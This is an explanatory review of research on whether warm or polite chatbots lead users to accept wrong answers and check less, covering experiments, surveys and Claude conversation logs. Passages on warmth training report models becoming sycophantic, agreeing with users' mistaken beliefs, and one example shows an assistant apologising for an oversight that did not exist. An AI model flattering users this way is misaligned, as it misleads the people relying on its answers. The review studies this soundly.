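The warm chatbot about doubled the odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer, which is not the same as doubling the chance. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer has odds of 1. Raising those odds to 2 raises the chance to 67%. For an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the researchers' model implies a rise from 35% with the neutral chatbot to 53% with the warm one. That would be a large effect,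 but the interval runs from almost no effect to nearly four times the odds.

The estimates for checking are too imprecise to rule out an effect of warmth. Averaged over all participants with a standard approximation, the website coefficient corresponds to a drop in website use from about 57% of questions to 53%, with an interval from a drop of 17 points to a rise of 8. Messages to the chatbot fell from about 24% of questions to 20%, with an interval from a drop of 14 points to a rise of 6.

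If politeness held people back, they should openly challenge the chatbot less but check other websites just as often. Messages did fall by a larger proportion than website visits, but chance could easily explain both changes. The number of messages is also a poor measure of challenges, because people who trusted chatbots more sent more messages, which would be strange if most messages expressed doubt.

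Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Agreement with the chatbot could still have risen, because each question had three wrong options. Someone who would otherwise have picked another wrong animal is no less accurate for picking the chatbot's answer, the mosquito. The interval for accuracy also includes a substantial fall, so users of the warm chatbot may have made more mistakes or only different ones.

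Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only for wrong answers. But the coefficient for right answers was nearly the same, so warmth probably made people readier to accept whatever the chatbot told them. In signal detection theory, this is a change in bias with no loss of sensitivity. The harm depends on how often the assistant is right. The chatbot in this experiment was right half the time, and warmth made no significant difference to participants' overall accuracy. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts more of its answers could make fewer mistakes in total, even while accepting more of its errors.

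### People who always check and people who never do

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The other 54 checked some answers but not others. They looked up the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than its right ones, and which question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked.

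General trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people visited ordinary websites. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average (1.15 points on a 7-point scale) looked up roughly 35% of answers, compared with 55% for people with average trust. This difference is much larger than the one between the warm and neutral chatbots. People with higher trust also consulted other AI tools less, but sent more messages to the chatbot they were using.

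Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had looked up six answers and caught three errors would have good reason to report low trust. One participant explained their distrust by writing that the chatbots "were mostly wrong". Checking may therefore have reduced trust, as well as trust reducing checking.

Measuring trust at the end also affects the estimates for warmth, because the analysis compared users of the two chatbots who reported equal trust. If the warm chatbot discouraged checking by making people trust it more, this comparison would hide part of the effect. The comparison suits the politeness claim better, because that claim predicts that people who trust an assistant equally will still check it less when it seems more like a person. The study found no such difference, but its estimates were too imprecise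 to rule one out.

Checking did not reliably lead people to the right answer either. The number of ordinary websites they visited was unrelated to their accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but people did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. The habit may be more common among people who are good at such questions.

### How far to trust the rise in agreement

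Of the eight main analyses that include warmth, only the one showing a rise in agreement gave a *p*-value below .05. If the tests were independent and warmth had no real effect, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The true chance is probably lower because the analyses overlap. However, the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, and the test of that prediction fell short of significance (*p* = .077).

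The warm style combined praise, emojis, emotional words and an offer of more help, so it is also unclear which of these, if any, mattered. Participants hadn't written the question that the chatbot praised, so the praise may have meant less to them than a compliment on their own question. They also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

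Participants probably checked more often than people do in ordinary life. Every page had a search button, and participants knew that a browser extension was recording the sites they visited. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to follow instructions.

Only seven participants mentioned warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a bad sign. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced participants subconsciously, which resembles Nass and Moon's idea that people are polite to computers without noticing. But most participants would also not have mentioned warmth if it had not influenced them.

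The experiment tests the last two of the five steps in the politeness claim, whether people check less and whether they accept more errors. Participants' ratings of warmth offer some evidence on step 1, since they suggest that people noticed the chatbot's social manner. Yazan and colleagues did not measure politeness or ask whether doubting the chatbot felt rude, so they have no evidence on steps 2 and 3.

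Politeness is a weak explanation for the rise in agreement. Participants disagreed with the chatbot by ticking a different box on a survey form, without telling it anything, so they had little reason to fear giving offence, unless politeness is so habitual that it affects private choices too. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from Pak and colleagues' chatbot when it was formally polite. It seems more likely that participants agreed with the warm chatbot because they liked or trusted it a little more.

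### Seeming human and being believed

A warm manner can make an assistant seem human, capable or understanding. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to separate these impressions. They had 115 people, mostly students, talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The chatbot varied in warmth and competence for 58 of them. For the others, it varied in two kinds of empathy: understanding the user's point of view and sharing the user's feelings. Each person tried nine versions and rated them on 7-point scales.

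| Change from the lowest level to the highest | Seemed more human | Trusted more |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Understanding the user's view | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | not significant |

Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Sharing feelings made the chatbot seem more human without increasing trust. Warmth may have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more capable, since people rated the warmest versions 0.40 points more competent than the least warm ones.

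Kadambi and colleagues write that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human, as if people found it falsely agreeable. Their statistics don't support this, because the effect of warmth on how human the chatbot seemed did not differ significantly between levels of competence.

In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the gain in trust (0.54 of the 0.60 points) came between minimal and medium warmth. Both chatbots in the fact-checking experiment were on the warm side, so if the same pattern holds there, the warmer one should have gained little extra trust. That is another reason to repeat the fact-checking experiment before relying on the rise in agreement. But Kadambi and colleagues' participants only rated the chatbots and did not have to decide whether to accept or check an answer.

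Such ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to compare the populations of pairs of countries, such as Colombia and Germany. After each choice, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time.

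Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, for intellectual abilities such as memory and planning, and for feelings such as fear and happiness. Those who thought it more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feeling took it slightly less often. The study found strong evidence that people who believed more in its consciousness did not follow its advice more, although they reported trusting ChatGPT more in general.

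If people accepted an assistant's answers to avoid hurting its feelings, those who believed most strongly that it had feelings should have been the most willing to switch to its answers. The result is some evidence against that, but it is a correlation, and most participants thought ChatGPT had little capacity for feelings. They rated that capacity at 12 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for intelligence. They also rejected its advice by pressing a key, which is very different from telling someone that they are wrong.

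Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried changing people's beliefs about language models. In the second of their two experiments, 604 people watched a short video that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, or watched no video. They then answered factual questions with responses from an invented model called Theta. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but those who watched it agreed with Theta about as often (76.6%) as people who had watched nothing (75.8%).

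The machine video did make a difference when Theta's answer contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of these answers and 87% of the consistent ones, a significantly bigger gap than among people who had watched no video. They seem to have read more carefully without becoming more suspicious in general. Careful reading only helps with errors that come with visible contradictions, and half of Theta's consistent answers were wrong too.

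Together with the population task, this result makes it doubtful that believing an assistant has a mind is enough to make people rely on it. But a five-minute video may influence people less than an assistant that is friendly in every reply.

### Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

Yazan and colleagues made the warm and neutral chatbots wrong equally often, but developers who train a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate. That would make it riskier not to check the model's answers.

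Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth makes chatbots less accurate, using five models, including GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained the models on these conversations, then asked them questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Error rates had ranged from 4% to 35% before the training and rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points after it.

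The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users regardless of the facts is called sycophancy, and it makes openly challenging the assistant less useful. A user who asks "wasn't it dolphins?" learns little from a "yes" if the assistant would have agreed with any animal. Looking the answer up avoids this problem.

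If warm models make more errors and users also accept a larger share of those errors, the two effects multiply. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user accepts 35% of those errors, or 7. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and the user accepts 53% of them, that makes about 14. These figures combine results from different models and tasks, so they illustrate the size of the risk rather than measure it.

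Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the replies either unchanged or rewritten to be warmer. Training on the unchanged replies lowered scores about as much. For example, a small Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either version. The researchers attribute the losses to the difference between the training conversations, which were long and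 varied, and the tests, which mostly asked single questions.

This doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well at mathematics as before, whereas Shi and colleagues' neutral training cut the Llama model's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.25. Shi and colleagues' training seems to have caused broader damage, perhaps because it used about ten times as many conversations.

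Shi and colleagues also trained models on examples that resembled the tests. Warm replies then had little effect on factual accuracy, but all three models did worse on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The Llama model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, and the others fell by 0.09 and 0.13. The test had only 125 items, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. All three models scored better on this test when their tone matched the task, for example firm when a user was mistaken and warm when a user was upset, than when they were always warm.

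Newer models can combine warmth with firmness if their instructions ask for both. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt told four models to hold their position under pressure while responding warmly to what users disclosed. It cut the sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A purely factual prompt lowered the rates by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed much more often to acknowledge what users had disclosed. So developers may be able to avoid much of the extra sycophancy without making an assistant cold, though users might still be more willing to accept the remaining errors.

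## What users do in real conversations with Claude

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and participants knew they were being studied. Records of ordinary conversations avoid both problems. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held on Claude's chat website during two weeks in April and May 2026.

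To protect users' privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Anthropic had a language model answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received totals and summaries. One question was how politely the user addressed Claude.

| Label | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Gives terse commands or bare requests, with nothing to soften them | 81.5% |
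| Neutral | Writes matter-of-factly, without the usual polite words | 11.6% |
| Polite | Writes "please" or "thank you", hedges, or shows appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Is dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Apologises or hedges excessively | 0.4% |

About 93% of conversations were blunt or neutral, and 6% were polite or deferential. It is safer to combine blunt and neutral because they are hard to tell apart, as neither kind of user bothers with "please". "Blunt" also sounds harsher than it is. The label covers someone who types only "first non-primate to recognise itself in a mirror", which is how most people write to a search engine.

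The model may have mislabelled many conversations. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and at first the model agreed with human readers only 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until it agreed every time, but a perfect score on the conversations used for the rewording is weak evidence that the model was accurate on the other quarter of a million. Still, if the model missed half of the courteous conversations, the true share would be only about 12%.

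### Why surveys find more politeness

Surveys give a very different picture. The widely repeated figure that about 70% of AI users are polite to it comes from a December 2024 poll of 1,028 people by Future, the publishing company that owns TechRadar. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of American AI users and 71% of British ones said they were polite to it. Only about half of the respondents used AI, so each percentage is based on roughly 250 people. TechRadar describes the same people as "polite" in one place and "always polite" in another.

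In *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), Ipsos asked British adults how often they used polite language with virtual assistants, chatbots and AI tools. Of the 1,807 who didn't answer "not applicable", 37% said always, 31% sometimes, 10% hardly ever and 14% never. The first two groups make up 67% after rounding, but Ipsos presents them under a headline about "3 in 4 British adults".

YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you", 18% always did and 17% never did. More than 40% of American users rarely or never did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 67% of Americans are always polite.

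An earlier YouGov poll, *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), asked 3,516 American adults about their views rather than their habits. None of the three possible answers drew more than 46%, so fewer than half thought people should be polite to chatbots.

The surveys and the Claude figures can both be right, partly because the surveys counted people, while Shao and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who is "sometimes" polite may be polite in one conversation out of ten. But that doesn't account for the 37% in the Ipsos poll who said they were always polite. If Claude's users resembled that sample, all held the same number of conversations, and nobody outside this group was ever polite, the group would be polite in only about one conversation out of six to give a total of 6%. They could be polite every time only if everyone else averaged about nine times as many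 conversations. Heavy users may well be curter than occasional ones, but a ninefold difference in use seems too large.

Other differences probably help explain the gap between the survey and the conversations. The model gave each conversation a single label, which may not reflect a "please" in the first of twelve messages, especially if politeness fades during an exchange. Claude's users are not representative of the British public, and some of the people surveyed may have been thinking of voice assistants. People also like to describe themselves as polite. Many may take the word to mean "not rude", and by that definition 99% of the conversations with Claude were polite.

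People's reasons for being polite matter more to the politeness claim than the exact percentage who are polite. In the Future poll, 82% of the polite Americans said they were just being nice, while the other 18% were polite as a precaution against a robot uprising. In the Ipsos poll, 36% of adults thought polite language made a helpful answer more likely, and only 13% agreed that AI can feel emotion. A user who says "please" to get a better answer has no reason to keep quiet when the answer is bad. None of these surveys covered whether people found it rude to question an assistant, so they offer some evidence for the first two steps of the claim and none for the third.

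### What users do with the answers

Shao and colleagues also had the model label how users mainly treated Claude's answers and how much was at stake. Among conversations with a task to rate, 20% involved "ephemeral" tasks, which are private and easy to undo, such as brainstorming. Another 24% involved "operational" tasks, which have moderate stakes, often within a team. "Consequential" tasks, which affect outsiders or are hard to undo, made up 44%. The remaining 12% were "high-stakes" tasks, which are irreversible or could have serious legal, financial or public effects.

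| Main response | What the user does | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Takes the answer as it is | Fell from 21% of ephemeral tasks to 13% of high-stakes ones |
| Understand | Asks for an explanation or more detail | Fell to 11% of consequential tasks, then rose to 21% of high-stakes ones |
| Adapt | Reworks the answer to suit their own needs | 46%, 49%, 60% and 52%, from the lowest stakes to the highest |
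| Critique | Takes a critical stance and asks for specific changes | Peaked at 18% of operational tasks |
| Reject | Visibly gives up on the answer | 1–2% at every level |

Most of these users did more than copy an answer, but much of what they did wasn't checking. Someone who asks for a shorter and friendlier cover letter adapts the answer without doubting any of it. "Critique" comes closest to an open challenge, although it also covers form. In Shao and colleagues' example, a user tells the assistant that it has misunderstood how an internet meme works. "Understand" is harder to classify, because "why does this clause matter?" can express curiosity or suspicion.

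That ambiguity affects the most important result in the table. Users adapted and criticised answers less with high-stakes tasks than with consequential ones, and asked for explanations more. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as users scrutinising the answers closely before relying on them, then warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Politeness doesn't obviously predict the change, since people should be more willing to risk giving offence when a mistake would do them more harm. It could predict the change if users saw Claude as an authority on law or finance. A simpler explanation is that most people don't know enough to find the flaw in a contract, so they ask what the contract means.

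### Whether the polite users were less critical

The user who typed "thanks!" after the wrong answer about elephants would probably count as both "polite" and "direct use". Comparing these two sets of labels would help show whether polite users challenge Claude less. Anthropic's data include such comparisons for every pair of labels, but Shao and colleagues report only the overall shares for politeness.

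A published comparison would also need careful reading, because the model's instructions for "direct use" mention that such users may thank Claude. A closing "thanks" could therefore put a conversation in both the polite and direct-use categories, and politeness would appear to go with uncritical use even if it had no effect on users.

Visible politeness can have only a limited effect on how often Claude is challenged, because courteous users account for only 6% of conversations. If they would normally challenge Claude as often as everyone else, but politeness stopped all of them from doing so, Claude would receive 6% fewer challenges overall.

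This limit applies only to politeness that shows in a user's wording. Someone who types a bare request may still feel awkward about contradicting the answer, but people who don't soften their requests probably treat Claude as having little face to protect.

Users were usually willing to act once something had visibly gone wrong. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations, counting anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to an invented fact. In 78.7% of these, the user took active steps to fix the problem. Some steps had nothing to do with doubt, such as pasting in a text that Claude couldn't open. But challenging Claude's reasoning led to progress in 81.5% of the conversations where users tried it, and correcting a factual error did so in 76.8%. Rewording a request tended to work less well, which suggests that an open challenge is often more useful. However,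 users may challenge Claude mainly when they already know they are right.

Errors that users missed, or noticed and left alone, are mostly in conversations that seemed to go smoothly. Nothing visibly goes wrong in the elephant conversation, for example, so a model reading the transcript would probably find no friction. The 78.7% figure is therefore not the share of Claude's errors that users challenge.

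Users sometimes challenge an answer that is correct. In one of the WildChat conversations that Shao and colleagues reprint, the user asked whether a settings file for a browser extension needs a name field. The file already had one, but the assistant apologised for the oversight and sent the same file again.

### Checks that leave no trace

Conversation logs show how many times users openly challenged an answer, but not how many answers were wrong. Because the logs contain only what users type, a user who silently doubts an answer looks the same as one who accepts it.

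Conversation logs also don't record web searches, phone calls to a colleague or questions to a different chatbot. Researchers therefore can't use them to see whether people who hold back from challenging Claude check its answers elsewhere, which would be the clearest sign of politeness. They also can't tell from the logs why someone stayed silent, because nobody randomly assigned users to a friendlier or plainer Claude.

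Surveys fill some of these gaps. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Five had never used a language model. Of the rest, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so depending on the situation, and 11% said they never did.

These people may be more careful than most, since the researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of German users verified AI-generated content, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. A similar share of Ryser and colleagues' own sample, 62%, check only some answers or none, and so also rely on unchecked output.

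Participants mostly said that whether they checked an answer depended on what was at stake and how plausible it looked. One was more likely to check when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, or when the answer seemed illogical. Another thought ChatGPT was reputable, a third assumed it took its information from valid Google sources, and one person blamed laziness.

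None of the reasons Ryser and colleagues report for not verifying answers involves politeness. This is weak evidence against the politeness claim, because only 3% of participants gave any reasons and the researchers didn't ask about awkwardness. People who are polite without noticing wouldn't mention it. Most of the checking participants described was also private, where politeness should matter least.

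People also don't always describe their own checking accurately. Some participants said they verified everything, then admitted to relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries. Several said they checked answers that looked wrong, but they may do this less than they think. In the browser records that Yazan and colleagues collected, people looked up the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than its right ones.

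### When the work looks finished

One pattern in Claude's logs lets us compare politeness with polished output as reasons for not checking. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 habits of skilled users in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on. However, Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes users who accepted the first answer and stopped there.

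Users who refined the work in this way were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Longer conversations give people more chances to do so, which could explain part of the difference.

Users behaved differently in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

| What users did | Difference from other conversations, in percentage points |
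|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

The last figure is the difference between two shares, though some reports have misread it as the share of users who question Claude. For example, if users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15% of ordinary conversations, they did so in 11.9% of conversations that produced a document or code.

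The drop is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because with this many conversations it is at least twice its standard error. It may also understate the change, because users refined their work more often when Claude produced something, and users who refine their work tend to question Claude more. Based on Anthropic's figures, the extra refining alone should have raised the share who questioned Claude by about 9% of its normal level.

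Politeness doesn't explain this pattern well. Claude presumably has much the same manner whether it is writing a paragraph or a spreadsheet, so users should feel equally reluctant to question it. Criticism may feel ruder when someone has gone to more trouble, but these users gave more detailed instructions and asked for changes more often, which people afraid of seeming ungrateful wouldn't keep doing.

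Polished output fits better than politeness as an explanation for why users don't check Claude's work. A tidy report prompts users to make requests about its layout and length but gives them no visible reason to doubt its content. Shao and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Claude did the task with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets, compared with 18.2% overall.

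But Anthropic didn't measure how polished the work looked, and it gives two other explanations that could account for the whole drop. Accuracy may matter less in these tasks, since an app's layout contains few facts to check. Users may also test the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code. Researchers could investigate by giving people the same text as either a plain message or a formatted report, then recording both their challenges and their outside checks. If polish makes people less careful, both should be lower for the report. If people are instead testing finished work elsewhere, outside checks should hold steady or rise.

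The answer would probably differ between kinds of work. Someone who runs a program will notice if it crashes, but presenting slides doesn't reveal that a statistic in them is made up.

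## Experiments that invite people to question or check

Conversation logs can't show why a user stayed silent. Experimenters can get closer to the reason by telling some people that questions are welcome and comparing them with people who aren't told this. If politeness keeps people quiet, those who are told should speak up more. Hospitals are a good place to start because a patient who questions a nurse may actually offend someone.

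### Asking a nurse about clean hands

Hospital staff who forget to clean their hands can carry infections between patients, and a patient who notices could remind them. *Patients' beliefs and perceptions of their participation to increase healthcare worker compliance* (Longtin et al., 2009) surveyed 194 patients at a large Swiss teaching hospital. About three-quarters said they would not feel comfortable asking a nurse or a doctor to clean their hands. 34% intended to ask a nurse and 30% a doctor, but with an explicit invitation from staff these figures rose to 83% and 78%.

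Fear of giving offence seems to be a large part of why patients don't remind staff to clean their hands. In a Ugandan survey of 854 patients, *Hand hygiene knowledge and practices among patients in selected health facilities*, about 480 named something that kept them from reminding staff. Of these, 74% named fear of offending staff, 27% shyness, and 13% doubt about whether asking was appropriate or necessary.

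The Swiss percentages are for intentions, but a trial in Geneva asked patients what they had done. On randomly chosen wards, staff were to give patients an information pack and personally invite them to remind staff about hand hygiene. Stewardson, Farquet and colleagues (2013), in *Patient and healthcare worker perception about patient participation in improving hand hygiene*, sent patients questionnaires after they had gone home. On the invitation wards, 5% said they had reminded a nurse, compared with 3% on the other wards. For doctors, the figures were 2% and 5%. Neither difference was significant.

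Many of these patients probably never received the invitation. Touveneau, Stewardson and colleagues (2011), in *Implementation of a patient participation strategy*, found earlier in the trial that the invitation wards gave the pack to only 36% of patients on average. If uninvited patients reminded nurses 3% of the time, the rate *r* among invited patients would have to satisfy

$$0.36\,r + 0.64 \times 3\% = 5\%$$

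which gives an *r* of about 9%. Allowing for chance, it could have been around 20%, which is still far below the 83% who said they would ask. Some of the gap is innocent, because a willing patient has nothing to say to a nurse who remembers. But that applies equally to both groups of wards, and the invitation made no clear difference between them.

Patients may also have sensed that some staff didn't mean the invitation. In a survey of 277 doctors and nurses by Longtin's group, only 3% had heard the question from a patient in the previous month, according to HealthDay. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that 37% refused to wear a badge inviting it, and 43% would be ashamed to admit having forgotten. An assistant has no such shame, so users might find its invitation easier to believe. Even so, users' predictions about how they would respond to an invitation are poor evidence of their actual behavior.

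### An assistant that says it isn't sure

The best-known AI experiment in this area changed how confident the assistant sounded but didn't give anyone permission to question it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions too difficult for a layperson to answer from memory. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The remaining participants had no AI and searched for themselves. Everyone could use any other source.

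People agreed with the plain assistant 80.9% of the time and with the one that hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure") 74.8% of the time, a significant drop. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges ("it's not clear"), agreement was 77.6% and accuracy 67.9%, neither significantly different from the plain version. The two hedged groups also did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this is weak evidence that the wording of the hedge matters, although later writers often cite it as proof that only the first-person wording works.

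An exploratory analysis gives a more detailed picture. The table shows how often people ended up with the correct answer.

| Answers people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
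| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Within each group, the impersonal hedge had more effect on whether people accepted the answer it was attached to. It led people to avoid wrong answers 15 points more often, but also to reject right answers 12 points more often. For the first-person hedge, those increases were 8 and 3 points.

The first-person group was better at catching wrong answers even when the assistant hadn't hedged (43.6%, against 33.0% with the plain assistant), but the impersonal group was not. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the assistant itself, while "it's not clear" made them warier of one answer. Participants' explanations fit this, as 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedging to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also significantly less keen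 to use the assistant again. However, the rates for catching wrong answers come from separate statistical models, and the researchers did not test this comparison.

The effect on outside checks was less clear. The three groups with AI answers didn't differ significantly in how often they opened the assistant's links or searched the web. Within the first-person group, people reported searching for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Yazan and colleagues call these self-reports noisy. One reason to agree is that participants said they had relied on the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of questions but clicked a link for only about one-third. Because the assistant's answers were prewritten, the experiment couldn't test whether people would openly challenge it.

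### Other ways of showing doubt

Only one later experiment comes close to a repetition, and it is very small. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot that sometimes began "I'm not sure". Participants opened the chatbot's source for 70% of these hedged answers and 30% of the others. They also accepted hedged answers less often, by 7 points when the source supported the answer and 10 points when it was irrelevant. The paper doesn't report results separately for right and wrong answers, so acceptance may have fallen as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

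Some of the figures also imply, oddly, that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. With six people, this may reflect one person's habits. The jump from 30% to 70% is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it supports little beyond that.

The exact phrase can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have little else to judge it by. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between relying on a model's trivia answer and looking it up. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Similar words affected Kim and colleagues' participants much less, perhaps because they also had a full answer with sources to weigh.

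Showing people more detail about an answer's uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The researchers put a search panel and links next to each answer and logged whether people used them. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red, and the fourth saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.

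| | Answer only | One score | Highlighted words | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Opened a link | 56% | no significant change | no significant change | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | no significant change | no significant change | 25% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%. People who saw the single score seem to have done slightly worse with both right and wrong answers, although the differences could be due to chance. Neither display significantly changed how much people checked answers elsewhere.

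Of these, the diagram is the closest to an assistant that argues against itself. It didn't change agreement, but it sharply reduced outside checks. One participant in that group explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. If so, they should have accepted fewer wrong answers, but they didn't. When an assistant argues against itself, people may feel that the answer has already been checked. The scores may also have contributed to the drop in checks, since the researchers added them at the same time as the arguments.

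People in this experiment also probably checked more than they would at home, because every question had a search panel beside it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, even though ChatGPT had the most engaged users of the systems compared.

### Standing notices

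Most assistants permanently display a warning that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Students who saw the warning switched diagnoses in 15.9% of cases, and those who didn't switched in 15.3%.

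The students were ignoring most of the advice anyway, so the warning could have only a limited effect. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a halving or doubling of the odds. And since both diagnoses were plausible by design, the trial can't show whether a warning makes people reject right answers. But among students who stuck to their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of the others. Explaining a disagreement is the closest behavior to an open challenge in any of these experiments, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .059). Perhaps the warning made some students more willing to argue without changing what they believed.

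A notice in the assistant's own voice did somewhat better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in photographs, such as jellybeans. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a line that began "Remember to verify this information" and explained that the assistant might lack context. The researchers compared groups on

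$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of good advice accepted}}{\text{share of bad advice accepted}}$$

A person who takes 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice has a ratio of 1.5. If a notice made that person half as likely to accept advice of either kind, the ratio would still be 1.5. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of three interventions that significantly improved the ratio, so it did more than make people generally suspicious.

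On the estimation task, people who saw the reminder moved their answers less toward the advice, which was poor as often as it was good. Their final answers were no more accurate than the control group's on either task. The published results cover how people changed their answers, but not whether they checked the advice elsewhere or challenged it. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and with more exposure people may well learn to ignore it, as they do with other warnings that appear whether or not anything is wrong.

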